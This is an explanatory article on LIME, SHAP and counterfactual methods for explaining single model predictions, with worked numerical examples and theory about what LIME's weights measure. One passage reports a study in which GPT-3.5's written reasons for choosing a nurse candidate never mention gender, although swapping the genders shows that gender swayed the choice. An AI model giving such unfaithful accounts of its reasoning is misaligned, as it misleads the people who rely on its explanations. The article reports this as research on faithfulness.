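# LIME and causal explanations of single predictions

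## What does it mean to explain one prediction?

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a method for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it for classifiers of text and images, and it has since become a common baseline against which researchers compare new methods. A second family of methods explains an output by describing how it would have changed if some property that a person can name had been different, such as the service in a restaurant review or the applicant's experience in a CV. Both families belong to the field called explainability or interpretability, which exists because many models that predict well are too complicated for anyone to find the reasons for a prediction by inspecting their internals.

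### One prediction and the whole model

A black-box model is one that we can run on as many inputs as we like, using only the outputs and not the computation in between. We write f for the model, x for one input and f(x) for the output. A method that needs only these inputs and outputs is called model-agnostic, because it works on any f.

Ribeiro and colleagues define explaining a prediction as showing a person words or pictures that convey how the parts of the input relate to the output. In their first example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation is a short list of symptoms, with sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can compare this list with her medical knowledge and decide whether to act on the prediction.

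Explaining one prediction (a local explanation) differs from explaining a whole model (a global explanation). A word may matter a great deal across thousands of reviews but not at all in a particular one, or the reverse. The two kinds of explanation also serve different decisions, since acting on one diagnosis requires knowing less about the model than using it in a hospital does.

Still, a local explanation can raise doubts about the whole model. Ribeiro and colleagues used a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism and got 94% right on messages held back from training. Their explanation of one prediction gave weight to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On a new set of web pages, split evenly between the two subjects,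 the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

### Two answers to "why 4?"

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a collection of restaurant reviews for testing explanation methods, illustrates its data with a toy review: "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." People rated it 4 stars out of 5 overall. Suppose that f, a model that reads reviews and predicts the stars, also returns 4. Explaining this prediction means saying why f returned 4.

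One kind of answer is a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input, here each word, a numerical weight for its contribution to the output. With invented numbers, an attribution might start from 3 stars, add 1.2 for "excellent", 0.2 for "decor" and 0.1 for "lobster", and subtract 0.5 for "rude", for a total of 4 stars. LIME computes such weights by deleting words at random, recording what f returns for each altered copy, and fitting a small linear model to the results.

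The other kind of answer describes how the prediction would change if something about the dinner had been different. If the waiter had been friendly, the review would have read differently, and in the toy example that version has a rating of 5. If f's prediction also rises from 4 to 5, then changing the service from bad to good has an effect of +1 star on this prediction. The individual effect is the change in the model's output for one input when one property changes. The papers call it the individual causal concept effect, or ICaCE.

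The −0.5 and the +1 both concern the rude waiter, but they don't contradict each other because they measure the effects of different changes. Deleting "rude" leaves a review with no information about how the waiter behaved, while making the waiter friendly adds something in the restaurant's favour. Much of the difficulty in comparing the two families comes from treating these numbers as if they measured the same effect.

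The question worth asking about a prediction depends on who is asking. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) argues that properties suit decision-makers because they condense a long text into terms that decision-makers already use. The CVs in its tests average 313 words, and an applicant's experience may show in a dozen places, so a reader given weights on single words would have to add them up. But someone has to list the properties beforehand. A list made for religious messages would probably not have included "Posting", whereas weights on words revealed its influence even though no one had suspected it.

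LIME's word weights came first, in 2016. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the average effect of a property on a model's output, mostly with images in mind. In 2022 Abraham and colleagues applied the idea to single texts, using reviews that people had edited one property at a time. In 2026 Toker and colleagues used texts that a language model wrote from explicit causal equations, so the equations, rather than an editor's judgement, determine the changed version of each text.

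### Properties, interventions and counterfactuals

A property is something about the input that a person can name and that can take different values. Most of the papers call it a concept. Abraham and colleagues consider four properties of the lobster review: food, ambiance, service and noise. Each can be positive, negative or unknown. Here the food and ambiance are positive, the service is negative, and the noise is unknown because the guest doesn't mention it.

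Intervening on a variable means setting it to a chosen value from outside, rather than observing the value it already has. Sending a friendly waiter to the table is an intervention on service. This is usually written do(service = positive), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

A counterfactual describes what would have happened in this same case if one thing had been different. An example is the review that the same guest would have written on the same evening, with the same lobster but a friendly waiter. A counterfactual concerns this one guest, whereas an intervention can apply to every restaurant in a city, in which case its effect is an average.

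To make "the same case" exact takes a structural causal model. It consists of variables, the equations by which some of them determine others, and outside noise, which stands for everything the equations leave out. Toker and colleagues wrote one for CVs. They code an applicant's age in three bands from 0 to 2, education in four levels from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), and work experience in three bands from 0 to 2, and they set

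experience = 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise,

rounded to a whole number and kept between 0 and 2. Take an applicant aged 33 to 44 (age 1) with a master's degree (education 2) and noise of zero. The sum is 1.1, which rounds to 1, or 6 to 10 years of experience. Now set the age to 45 to 55 (age 2) and keep this applicant's noise as it was. Age also has a part in the equation for education, but suppose that the degree comes out the same. The sum is then 1.6, which rounds to 2, or 11 to 25 years. That is the counterfactual applicant: the same person as far as the noise goes, but older, with whatever follows from being older. The equations are made up, with American labour statistics as a loose guide, and Toker and colleagues make no claim that the labour market works this way.

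Two roles that a variable can play in such a model need names:

- A confounder is a common cause of two other things. In the CV model age raises both education and experience, which is part of the reason why degrees and experience go together among these applicants.
- A mediator is a step on the path from a cause to its effect. Gender does not appear in the equation for the applicant's quality, but it does appear in the one for education, and education appears in the one for quality. Education is a mediator between gender and quality.

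*Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) uses language models to rewrite texts with one property changed, holding the confounders fixed and letting the mediators change. To measure only the property's direct effect, it holds the mediators fixed as well. The question "what if this applicant had been a man?" can therefore mean changing only the applicant's gender, or also changing the applicant's education to what it would have been for a man. An explanation that gives a number for gender is incomplete unless it specifies which of these changes it measures, and two methods can disagree simply because they measure different ones.

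Nobody knows the equations or the noise behind a real review, so the counterfactual review is always an approximation, whether it is a person's edit, a language model's rewrite or a similar review by another guest.

### Why going together is not enough

The much easier method of comparing what f returns for reviews with good service and reviews with bad service would not isolate the effect of service, because service is correlated with other properties. Restaurants that train their waiters well may also have better kitchens. A model that used only what the reviews said about the food would then give higher ratings, on average, to the reviews with good service.

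Goyal and colleagues built a dataset of images that each show one bar, either horizontal (class 0) or vertical (class 1), in red or green. In their biased data, 90% of the horizontal bars are red and 90% of the vertical bars are green. If the two orientations are equally common and the classifier makes no mistakes, its average output is 0.9 for green bars and 0.1 for red ones. Judged by association alone, colour makes a difference of 0.8.

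Goyal and colleagues then recoloured the bars and changed nothing else in the image. The network's predictions stayed the same. With enough training data, it had learned to ignore colour, so the causal effect of colour on its output was zero. TCAV, an earlier method that scores a property by the direction it takes in a network's internal representation, still gave colour a score of 1.0. On a balanced version of the data, where colour and orientation were not correlated, TCAV's score was also zero. Goyal and colleagues think the correlation between colour and orientation probably caused the high score.

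This toy example, with two colours and two classes, shows only that the error can happen. Goyal and colleagues also limit their criticism to explanations of a model's behaviour over a whole class of images. For a single image, the pixels completely determine the output, so a method that changes those pixels and measures the result has no confounding in this simple sense. Confounding can return for single predictions when a method draws on other examples, for instance by comparing the lobster review with reviews by other guests who had a friendly waiter and perhaps also a better lobster.

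### Faithful and plausible

The bars also show that the thing to explain is the model rather than the world it describes. People raised their rating from 4 stars to 5 when the waiter became friendly. If f ignores service and stays at 4, the correct explanation is that service has no effect on f's prediction, even though it affects people's ratings.

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it matches what drives the model's output, and plausible to the extent that it matches what people think should drive it. If f ignores service, an explanation that puts a large negative weight on "rude" is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, criticize many authors for conflating the two properties, which they consider dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation,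 and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but wrong, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) describes a case in which a model's stated reasons omit something that influenced its choice. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, whether a 54-year-old man who was highly intelligent and compassionate or a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and solved problems well was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its written explanations mentioned traits or skills in 85% of cases, age in 62%, and gender in none. The researchers then swapped only the candidates' genders. If gender had played no part, the 26-year-old should have stayed ahead, but the 54-year-old, now a woman, was chosen 70% of the time. Again, no explanation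 mentioned gender, and one now presented her age as an advantage because it suggested more life and work experience. Each explanation is plausible by itself, and the influence of gender shows only when the genders are swapped. Explanations that assign weights to words, as LIME's do, can mislead in the same way.

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. An explanation that points to the snow is faithful to this classifier, even though it is a poor account of what makes an animal a wolf. Such explanations were also useful. Of 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning, 10 trusted the classifier before seeing explanations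 and 3 afterwards, while the number who named snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right is therefore not a test of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they wouldn't need the explanation. They are equally wary of measuring whether explanations help people do a task. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better at the task with its help, but they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the model reached its answers.

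They also doubt that any method will ever be strictly faithful, since an explanation simpler than the model must lose something. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Even that is hard to measure, because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly. Researchers rely instead on proxies, each with its own assumptions. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such measurements, the conclusions can vary from one task or model to another, and how to validate faithfulness remains an open problem.

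## How does LIME compute an explanation?

To explain a prediction, LIME makes altered copies of the input, runs the model f on them, and fits a simple model, called the surrogate, to f's outputs. The surrogate's weights make up the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues assume that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around a single case. Their example is a winding boundary between two classes, which a straight line follows well enough near one point, though not elsewhere.

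### Masks and perturbations

The first step is to choose the parts that the explanation will refer to. The interpretable representation lists these parts and marks each as on or off. For text, the parts are the distinct words. The lobster review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", has seven distinct words, all on, so its representation, written x′, is a row of seven ones.

This list can differ from the input that f works with. Many text models turn words into embeddings, long rows of numbers that a reader can't interpret. LIME can still explain such a model in words, because it only needs a way to turn a row of ones and zeros back into an input for f.

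The choice of parts limits what an explanation can express. For example, Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so listing which patches are present or absent cannot explain the prediction.

LIME then draws random masks. A mask z′ is a row of zeros and ones as long as x′, where a zero means that the part is missing. In the text version, LIME first picks how many words to delete, with every number equally likely, and then randomly picks which ones. For the lobster review the mask might be (1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1), which deletes "and", "but" and "rude". Mapping the mask back to a real input gives the perturbation z, here "Excellent lobster decor waiter". LIME runs f on z and stores the mask together with the output, say 4.4 stars. If f is a classifier, f(z) is the probability of one class, and each class needs its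 own explanation.

Seven words allow only 2⁷ = 128 masks, so one could try them all. A text with 50 distinct words allows more than a quadrillion, so LIME tries only a sample of them.

### Weighting by distance

"Excellent lobster decor waiter" is still recognisably the same review, while "but" on its own is not. LIME therefore gives each perturbation a weight that falls with its distance from the original:

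π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D is a distance measure and σ is the kernel width. The weight is 1 at distance zero, about 0.37 at distance σ, and about 0.02 at 2σ. A small σ makes the fit depend almost entirely on near-copies of the input, and a large σ makes all perturbations count about equally.

For text, D is the cosine distance between the mask and the row of ones, which equals 1 minus the square root of the fraction of words that remain. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020), which studied the public code as of October 2020, gives the exponent as −D²/(2ν²), where the width ν is 0.25 by default. With the default width, a copy of the lobster review gets a weight of 0.96 with one word missing, 0.62 with three missing, and 0.05 with six missing.

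The weight depends only on how many words are missing. Deleting "rude" therefore changes the weight as much as deleting "and", although a reader would hardly notice the missing "and". Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width, and they consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

### The objective

Ribeiro and colleagues state the general problem as

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

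The symbols have the following meanings:

- ξ(x) is the explanation of the prediction for x.
- G is a family of models simple enough for a person to read, such as linear models or short decision trees, and g is one of them.
- L(f, g, π_x) measures how badly g imitates f near x, where the weights π_x determine what counts as near.
- Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, for instance by the depth of a tree or the number of non-zero weights.

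"Argmin" means the g that makes the sum smallest. The objective therefore balances how well g imitates f against how simple g is. A surrogate with a weight for every word of a long CV might imitate f well, but it would be too long for most people to read.

For most purposes LIME means one version of this problem, in which g is linear:

g(z′) = w₀ + w₁z′₁ + w₂z′₂ + … + w_d z′_d

Here d is the number of parts, z′₁ is 1 if the first part is present and 0 if not, w₁ is the weight of that part, and w₀ is the intercept, the surrogate's output when every part is missing. (The 2016 paper leaves out w₀ in its formula, but the public code fits one.) The loss L is the weighted squared error,

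L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

where the sum runs over all the sampled perturbations. Each term compares what f returned for the altered input with what the surrogate gives for the corresponding mask. Squaring makes one large error cost more than several small ones, and the factor π_x(z) makes an error on a near-copy cost more than the same error on a distant one.

### Choosing K parts

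In the linear version, Ω is zero if at most K weights are nonzero and infinite otherwise, so K strictly limits the length of the explanation. The 2016 experiments used 6 or 10 words. Finding the best K parts exactly would mean comparing every selection, and there are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 words out of 50.

As a shortcut, LIME selects parts with the Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights. Under a heavy penalty, all the weights are zero. As the penalty becomes lighter, parts enter the model with nonzero weights. When the limit of K is reached, LIME keeps the K parts then in the model. It fits the surrogate again by least squares on only those parts, without the penalty, which would pull the weights towards zero. A word that isn't selected doesn't appear in the explanation, but f may still use it.

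The public code differs from this procedure. According to the LIME package's documentation, the default for K up to 6 is forward selection, which adds one part at a time to the model. For a larger K, the code fits all the parts once and keeps those with the largest weights, though users can still choose the Lasso. The final fit is a ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared weights. Mardaoui and Garreau calculate that this penalty hardly matters with 5,000 perturbations and a few dozen distinct words. Still, researchers who report results "for LIME" have usually run a program that differs from the paper's algorithm in these details, so they need to report their settings.

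The code returns the weights, the surrogate's output for the original input, and an R² score, which is the share of the variation in f's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. The last two help users judge local fidelity. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend showing users an estimate of this fidelity because f may be so nonlinear, even close to x, that no short list of weights describes it well.

### Text, images and tables

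The fitting step is the same for every kind of data, but the meaning of "off" depends on the kind of data, so the meaning of a weight does too.

When LIME removes a word from a text, it deletes every occurrence by default, so a review with "good" in ten places loses all ten at once. This suits a model that only counts words. For a model that uses word order, the LIME package's documentation recommends treating each position separately and replacing removed words with a placeholder. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024), which analyses LIME on a transformer (the architecture behind current language models), also replaces removed words, using the model's token for unknown words. Deletion and replacement produce different inputs, so f may give different outputs.

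For images, the parts are superpixels, contiguous patches of similar colour. The 2016 paper turns a missing patch grey. The public code instead fills it with the patch's own average colour unless the user chooses another, as Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) explain in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* They point out that if a patch already looks much like its average, replacing it changes little, and its weight can be near zero even though the patch matters to f. LIME could therefore miss the snow behind the wolves, the cue exposed in its most famous example, because a patch of even white snow would look the same after the replacement.

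The image version also samples differently, switching each superpixel on or off with probability 1/2. One of Garreau and Mardaoui's illustrations has 72 superpixels, so nearly every perturbed image keeps between 23 and 49 of them. The fit is therefore based on images with roughly half their superpixels hidden, and hardly ever on images missing only one or two.

For tables, LIME divides each numerical column into bins, which by default are quartiles, each holding a quarter of the training data. Suppose that the boundaries for work experience are 3, 7 and 12 years, and that the applicant has 8. The corresponding part of the explanation is "between 7 and 12 years". To make a perturbation, LIME picks one of the four bins at random for each column, independently of the other columns, and then draws a value inside that bin. According to *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), the value comes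 from a normal distribution cut off at the edges of the bin, with a mean and variance taken from the training data. The mask has a 1 for each column where the new value falls in the applicant's bin. For a column of categories, such as occupation, LIME draws a category according to the frequencies in the training data and writes a 1 if it matches the applicant's.

A tabular weight therefore compares being in the applicant's bin with being in any other. Applicants with 1 and 20 years of experience both count as "off", so if f rises steadily with experience, the two can cancel and leave a weight near zero. Moving from 8 to 11 years does not change the mask. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) notes that binning breaks the obvious link between LIME's weights and the slope of f.

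These are the main defaults of the public code:

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts | distinct words | superpixels | columns |
| Meaning of "off" | word missing everywhere | patch in its average colour | another bin or category |
| Distance | cosine | cosine | Euclidean |
| Perturbations | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Kernel width | 0.25 (25 in the code, which multiplies the distance by 100) | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |

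*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) surveys the many variants of LIME that change one or more of these steps, including how to perturb the input.

### Cost, and which explanations to show

Almost all the computing time goes to running f. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under 3 seconds on a laptop to explain one prediction of a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees (here 1,000), using 5,000 perturbations. Explaining one prediction of Inception, an image network from Google, took about 10 minutes. Those times reflect the hardware of 2016, but computing time still grows with the number of perturbations and the time f takes to process each one. The size of the training data doesn't affect the computing time.

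A person who wants to judge the whole model can read only a few explanations, and Ribeiro and colleagues propose submodular pick to choose them. LIME first explains a large set of inputs and collects the absolute weights in a table W, with a row for each input i and a column for each word j. The importance of word j is I_j = √(Σ_i W_ij), so a word that helps to explain many predictions ranks high. The value of a selection is the total importance of all the words that appear in it at least once. This favours variety, because a second explanation with the same words adds nothing. Finding the best selection of B explanations is computationally hard, so the method starts with the most valuable explanation and keeps adding whichever one contributes the most new importance. Each addition is worth less the more words the selection already covers, a property called submodularity, which guarantees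 that this greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. For images, the method needs features that are comparable across pictures, such as colour histograms, because patch 12 of one photograph does not correspond to patch 12 of another.

### A worked example: "not good"

Take a text of two words, "not good", and let f be the probability that a sentiment classifier assigns to "positive". There are four masks, so no sampling is necessary. The outputs are invented:

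- f("not good") = 0.1
- f("good") = 0.9
- f("not") = 0.3
- f(empty text) = 0.5

The surrogate is g = w₀ + w_not × z′_not + w_good × z′_good, where w₀ is the intercept. We keep both words and fit the surrogate without a penalty.

Suppose first that all four texts count equally. The weight for "not" is then the average output with the word minus the average output without it: (0.1 + 0.3)/2 − (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = −0.50. The same calculation for "good" gives (0.1 + 0.9)/2 − (0.3 + 0.5)/2 = +0.10. The surrogate's average output must equal the model's average output of 0.45, so the intercept is 0.65. According to this explanation, "not" lowers the prediction and "good" raises it slightly.

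Now let the weights be 1 for "not good", 0.5 for each single word and 0.1 for the empty text, as a kernel would do in favour of near-copies. The quickest way to the answer is through the errors. For any linear surrogate,

g("not good") − g("good") − g("not") + g(empty) = 0,

because the terms cancel. For f, the same sum is 0.1 − 0.9 − 0.3 + 0.5 = −0.6. This is the interaction of the two words, the part of f's behaviour that no sum of separate word weights can reproduce. The surrogate has to be wrong by a total of 0.6 over the four texts, and the fitting can only decide where the errors go.

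Minimising the weighted squared error makes weight times error equally large for every text. A text with a tenth of the weight therefore takes ten times the error. With weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the errors stand in the ratio 1 : 2 : 2 : 10, which makes them 0.04, 0.08, 0.08 and 0.40. The surrogate is too high for "not good" and the empty text, and too low for the single words:

| Text | f | g, equal weights | Weight | g, unequal weights |
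|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not good" | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.14 |
| "good" | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| "not" | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| empty | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

The intercept is 0.90, the surrogate's value for the empty text. The weight of "not" is 0.22 − 0.90 = −0.68, and the weight of "good" is 0.82 − 0.90 = −0.08. The classifier and its four outputs are unchanged, but "good" now counts slightly against a positive prediction.

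The sign changes because "good" has two different effects on f. Next to "not" it lowers the output by 0.2 (from 0.3 to 0.1), and on its own it raises the output by 0.4 (from 0.5 to 0.9). The surrogate has only one coefficient for the word, so it averages the two effects. Equal weights count each effect as half, giving +0.10, while the unequal weights count the first as four fifths, giving −0.08. LIME's default text kernel is even more unequal, with weights of 1, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.0003 for a two-word text. If each text is used once, the coefficients are −0.20 for "good" and −0.80 for "not", and the intercept is 1.10, which is not a possible probability. In a real run LIME draws masks at random, and a text that comes up twice counts twice, so the sampling scheme also affects the average.

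Local fidelity can't show which sign is right, because each surrogate is the best possible under its own weights. R² is 0.74 for the first and 0.89 for the second, but the second surrogate's large error on the empty text barely lowers its score because that text has little weight. Someone who wants to know what "good" does in this sentence, with "not" in front of it, has reason to prefer the negative coefficient, while the positive one describes the word's average effect over all the ways of shortening the text.

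Mardaoui and Garreau observed this effect in practice when they plotted LIME's weight for the word "came" in one document against the kernel width. The weight was negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2, so someone using the default of 0.25 would see only the positive value.

A companion paper, *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), uses LIME to explain why a neural network classified the sentence "This is not bad." as positive. LIME gives both "not" and "bad" positive weights. According to the paper, only the combination of the two words made the prediction positive, but the surrogate has no term for combinations, so it credits each word separately. A reader who looked at each weight on its own might conclude that the network treats "bad" as a positive word.

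### The same fit with SHAP's weights

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaces LIME's kernel with one that follows from stated requirements. Its numbers are Shapley values, a concept from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. To find the Shapley value of a word, add the words to the empty text one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change in f when that word arrives. Lundberg and Lee show that only these values meet three conditions together. One is local accuracy, which requires the intercept and the weights to add up exactly to f(x). Another is consistency: if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, its value must not fall. (The third, missingness, gives no credit to parts absent from the input.) They also show that a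 linear fit like LIME's returns Shapley values if one drops the limit on its length and sets the weight of a mask to

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where M is the number of parts, s is the number that are on, and C(M, s) is the number of masks with s parts on. For ten words, a mask with one word on gets a weight of 0.1, as does a mask with nine on, while a mask with five on gets 0.0014. LIME's default kernel gives 0.02, 0.98 and 0.50 for the same masks. At s = 0 and s = M the formula divides by zero and the weight is infinite, which forces the surrogate to match f exactly on the empty text and on the full text.

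In the example, "good" changes the output by +0.4 when it is added first and by −0.2 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.10. For "not" the changes are −0.2 and −0.8, which average −0.50. The equal-weight fit gave the same weights, but the intercept is now f(empty) = 0.5. The prediction for "not good" is therefore 0.5 − 0.50 + 0.10 = 0.1, which matches f exactly, whereas the equal-weight fit predicted 0.25. The total error of 0.6 now falls on the two single-word texts, 0.3 on each.

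With more than two words, the equal-weight fit and the Shapley values generally differ. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) identifies the equal-weight results as Banzhaf values, which average a word's effect over all combinations of the other words. As the kernel becomes very narrow, each word's weight approaches the change from deleting that word alone.

Lundberg and Lee call LIME's kernel heuristic, but their theorem gives a reason to use SHAP's kernel instead only if one wants the three conditions. The theorem also doesn't settle what input f should receive when a word is missing. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say this is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods. One can fill in missing parts with values drawn regardless of the remaining parts, or only with values that tend to occur alongside them. The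 two approaches agree only when the parts are statistically independent. SHAP's kernel also puts infinite weight on the input with everything missing, which in our example is the empty text. No reviewer would submit that text, and the classifier's output of 0.5 on it may mean very little.

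## What do LIME's weights measure, and how far can they be trusted?

LIME draws its perturbations at random, so the weights from any one run are estimates. Damien Garreau derived the values that the weights approach as the number of perturbations grows, working with Ulrike von Luxburg on tabular data and with Dina Mardaoui on text and images. These results give each weight a definite meaning, though often not the one a reader would assume.

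### The values behind the estimates

The main theorem has nearly the same form for all three kinds of data. With enough perturbations, LIME's weights lie within any chosen tolerance of a fixed list of numbers, β, with probability as close to 1 as desired. β depends only on the model f, the input and LIME's settings.

The theorem assumes that the outputs of f stay within a finite range, as any probability or star rating does. It also assumes that the surrogate comes from plain weighted least squares, without the ridge penalty in the public code, though leaving out the penalty makes little difference at the default settings. LIME must keep all the parts instead of selecting K of them, so the theorem doesn't cover the short lists that many users ask for. For tables, every column must be numerical and the input must fall inside the bins.

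It is also little help in choosing the number of perturbations. For images, the sufficient number grows with d⁷ × e^(4/ν²), where d is the number of patches and ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷, while LIME uses 1,000 perturbations. The evidence that ordinary runs come close to β is therefore experimental. Mardaoui and Garreau ran LIME 100 times with default settings on a Yelp review of 35 distinct words, using a small decision tree as f, and the weights clustered around the calculated values. Garreau and Mardaoui found the same in five runs on an image of a handwritten digit. In both cases, f was much simpler than the models people usually want to explain.

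### Why explanations add up

If f is the sum of two models, its explanation is the sum of their explanations. The reason lies in how least squares works. Each weight is a sum of the model's outputs, each multiplied by a factor:

w_j = a_j1 × f(z₁) + a_j2 × f(z₂) + … + a_jn × f(z_n)

The factors a_j1, a_j2 and so on depend on the masks and the kernel, but not on f. When f = f₁ + f₂, every output is the sum of the outputs of f₁ and f₂, so w_j is the sum of their weights for part j. With the same perturbations, this equality is exact. It also holds with the ridge penalty, which changes the factors but doesn't make them depend on f. It fails once LIME selects K parts, because the selection depends on the outputs.

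This makes some complicated models easier to analyse. A random forest that predicts a number averages the outputs of its trees, so LIME's weights for the forest are the averages of its weights for the trees. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* bounds how much the weights can change when a model changes slightly. For example, if two models' outputs never differ by more than 0.01 on a table with ten columns, the difference between their lists of weights has a length of at most about 0.14 at the default settings.

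We can also check LIME on simple models, where the right explanation is obvious. If f returns 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, that word's weight is 1 and all the others are 0. If f is a linear model of word scores, Mardaoui and Garreau calculate that each weight is about 1.36 times the word's contribution to the output. The factor is above 1 because their model rescales the scores of each text to a fixed length, so deleting some words raises the scores of those that remain. For tables, a column that f ignores gets a weight of zero, apart from sampling noise.

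### Averages with and without a part

The formula for β is easiest to read when the kernel is so wide that all perturbations count equally. For an image, the weight of patch j is then

β_j = 2 × (E[f(x) | z_j = 1] − E[f(x)])

where E stands for the average over LIME's perturbed images and z_j = 1 means that patch j is visible. LIME hides each patch half the time, so the overall average E[f(x)] lies exactly midway between the average with the patch and the average without it. The formula therefore simplifies to

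β_j = E[f(x) | z_j = 1] − E[f(x) | z_j = 0].

A patch's weight is the model's average output when the patch is visible minus its average output when the patch is hidden. If the model gives "wolf" an average probability of 0.6 with the patch of snow and 0.2 without it, the snow's weight is 0.4. The averages are over images in which about half of the other patches are also hidden, so 0.4 is not the drop that would follow from hiding only the snow in the original photograph.

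That difference matters most when the output depends on several patches jointly. Suppose that f returns 1 if it finds a complete shape and 0 otherwise, and that hiding any patch containsome of the shape destroys it. If the whole shape lies in one patch, that patch gets a weight of 1. If it extends over four patches, each affects the output only when the other three are visible, which happens in one perturbed image out of eight, so each gets a weight of 1/8. Garreau and Mardaoui prove for shape detectors in general that when the shape covers p patches, each gets a weight of about 1/2^(p−1). Yet hiding any one of the four patches in the original image would still change the output from 1 to 0. A patch can therefore have a small weight even though the prediction requires it, and cutting the image into finer patches makes the weights smaller.

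For tables, LIME makes the same comparison between the applicant's bin and the other bins, whose effects can cancel. Whether they cancel can depend on the number of bins alone. Take a linear f that adds the value of a column to its output, and suppose the values are spread evenly from −10 to 10. With four bins, the bin means are −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5, and an input in the third bin gets a weight of 2.5 minus the average of the other three means, or about 3.3. With five bins, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8, and an input in the middle bin gets a weight of 0. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* reports this experiment with ten columns. Changing the number of bins from four to five moved all ten weights close to zero, even though f and the input stayed the same.

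Two inputs that fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if f returns different values for them. Explanations can also differ considerably between two almost identical inputs if a bin boundary separates them.

### The kernel width

For a table with ten columns, the default width in the source file *lime tabular*, 0.75 × √(number of columns), comes to 2.37. (*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* prints the square root of 0.75 times the number of columns, which would be 2.74.)

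On tabular data, too narrow a kernel makes LIME's surrogate give nearly the same value for every input instead of a more local explanation. With ten columns and four bins each, only about one perturbation in a million matches the applicant's bins in every column. At a kernel width of 0.5, nearly all the others have a weight close to zero, and the weights of 5,000 perturbations add up to about 0.14, compared with about 2,600 at the default width. The ridge penalty is the same size in both cases. It is negligible next to 2,600 but outweighs the data at 0.14, so the fit sets all the surrogate's coefficients almost to zero. The few perturbations that keep full weight all have the same mask, all ones, so they can't show what happens when a column leaves its bin.

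*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* states that the weights go to zero as the width does. This result requires the penalty. The paper also proves that, without the penalty, the width has no effect on the weights when f is linear.

A weight can change sign when a very narrow kernel is replaced by a very wide one, as "good" did in the two-word example, because the width determines how much each combination of the other columns counts. In a test on wine data, with 100 runs at each width, one of the four weights plotted changed sign. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, which reports the test, calls this worrying and recommends a large width, where the weights no longer depend on the width. But a large width gives up much of the locality that the kernel was meant to provide.

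### Different answers on repeated runs

Critics often call LIME unstable. In the simplest sense, this means that two runs on the same input give different weights. According to *GLIME* (2023), which proposes variants of LIME, this happens mainly at small kernel widths. Most perturbations then have almost no weight in the fit, which therefore depends on only a few of them. Giving all perturbations equal weight made LIME more stable. The proposed variants needed only 200 to 400 perturbations for stable explanations.

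Recent measurements on tabular data look much better for LIME. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, explained the predictions of a neural network with four hidden layers on eight public datasets. They ran LIME repeatedly on each input and computed the cosine similarity between the lists of weights, where 1 means the lists are proportional. With a linear surrogate, the averages ranged from 0.980 to 0.999.

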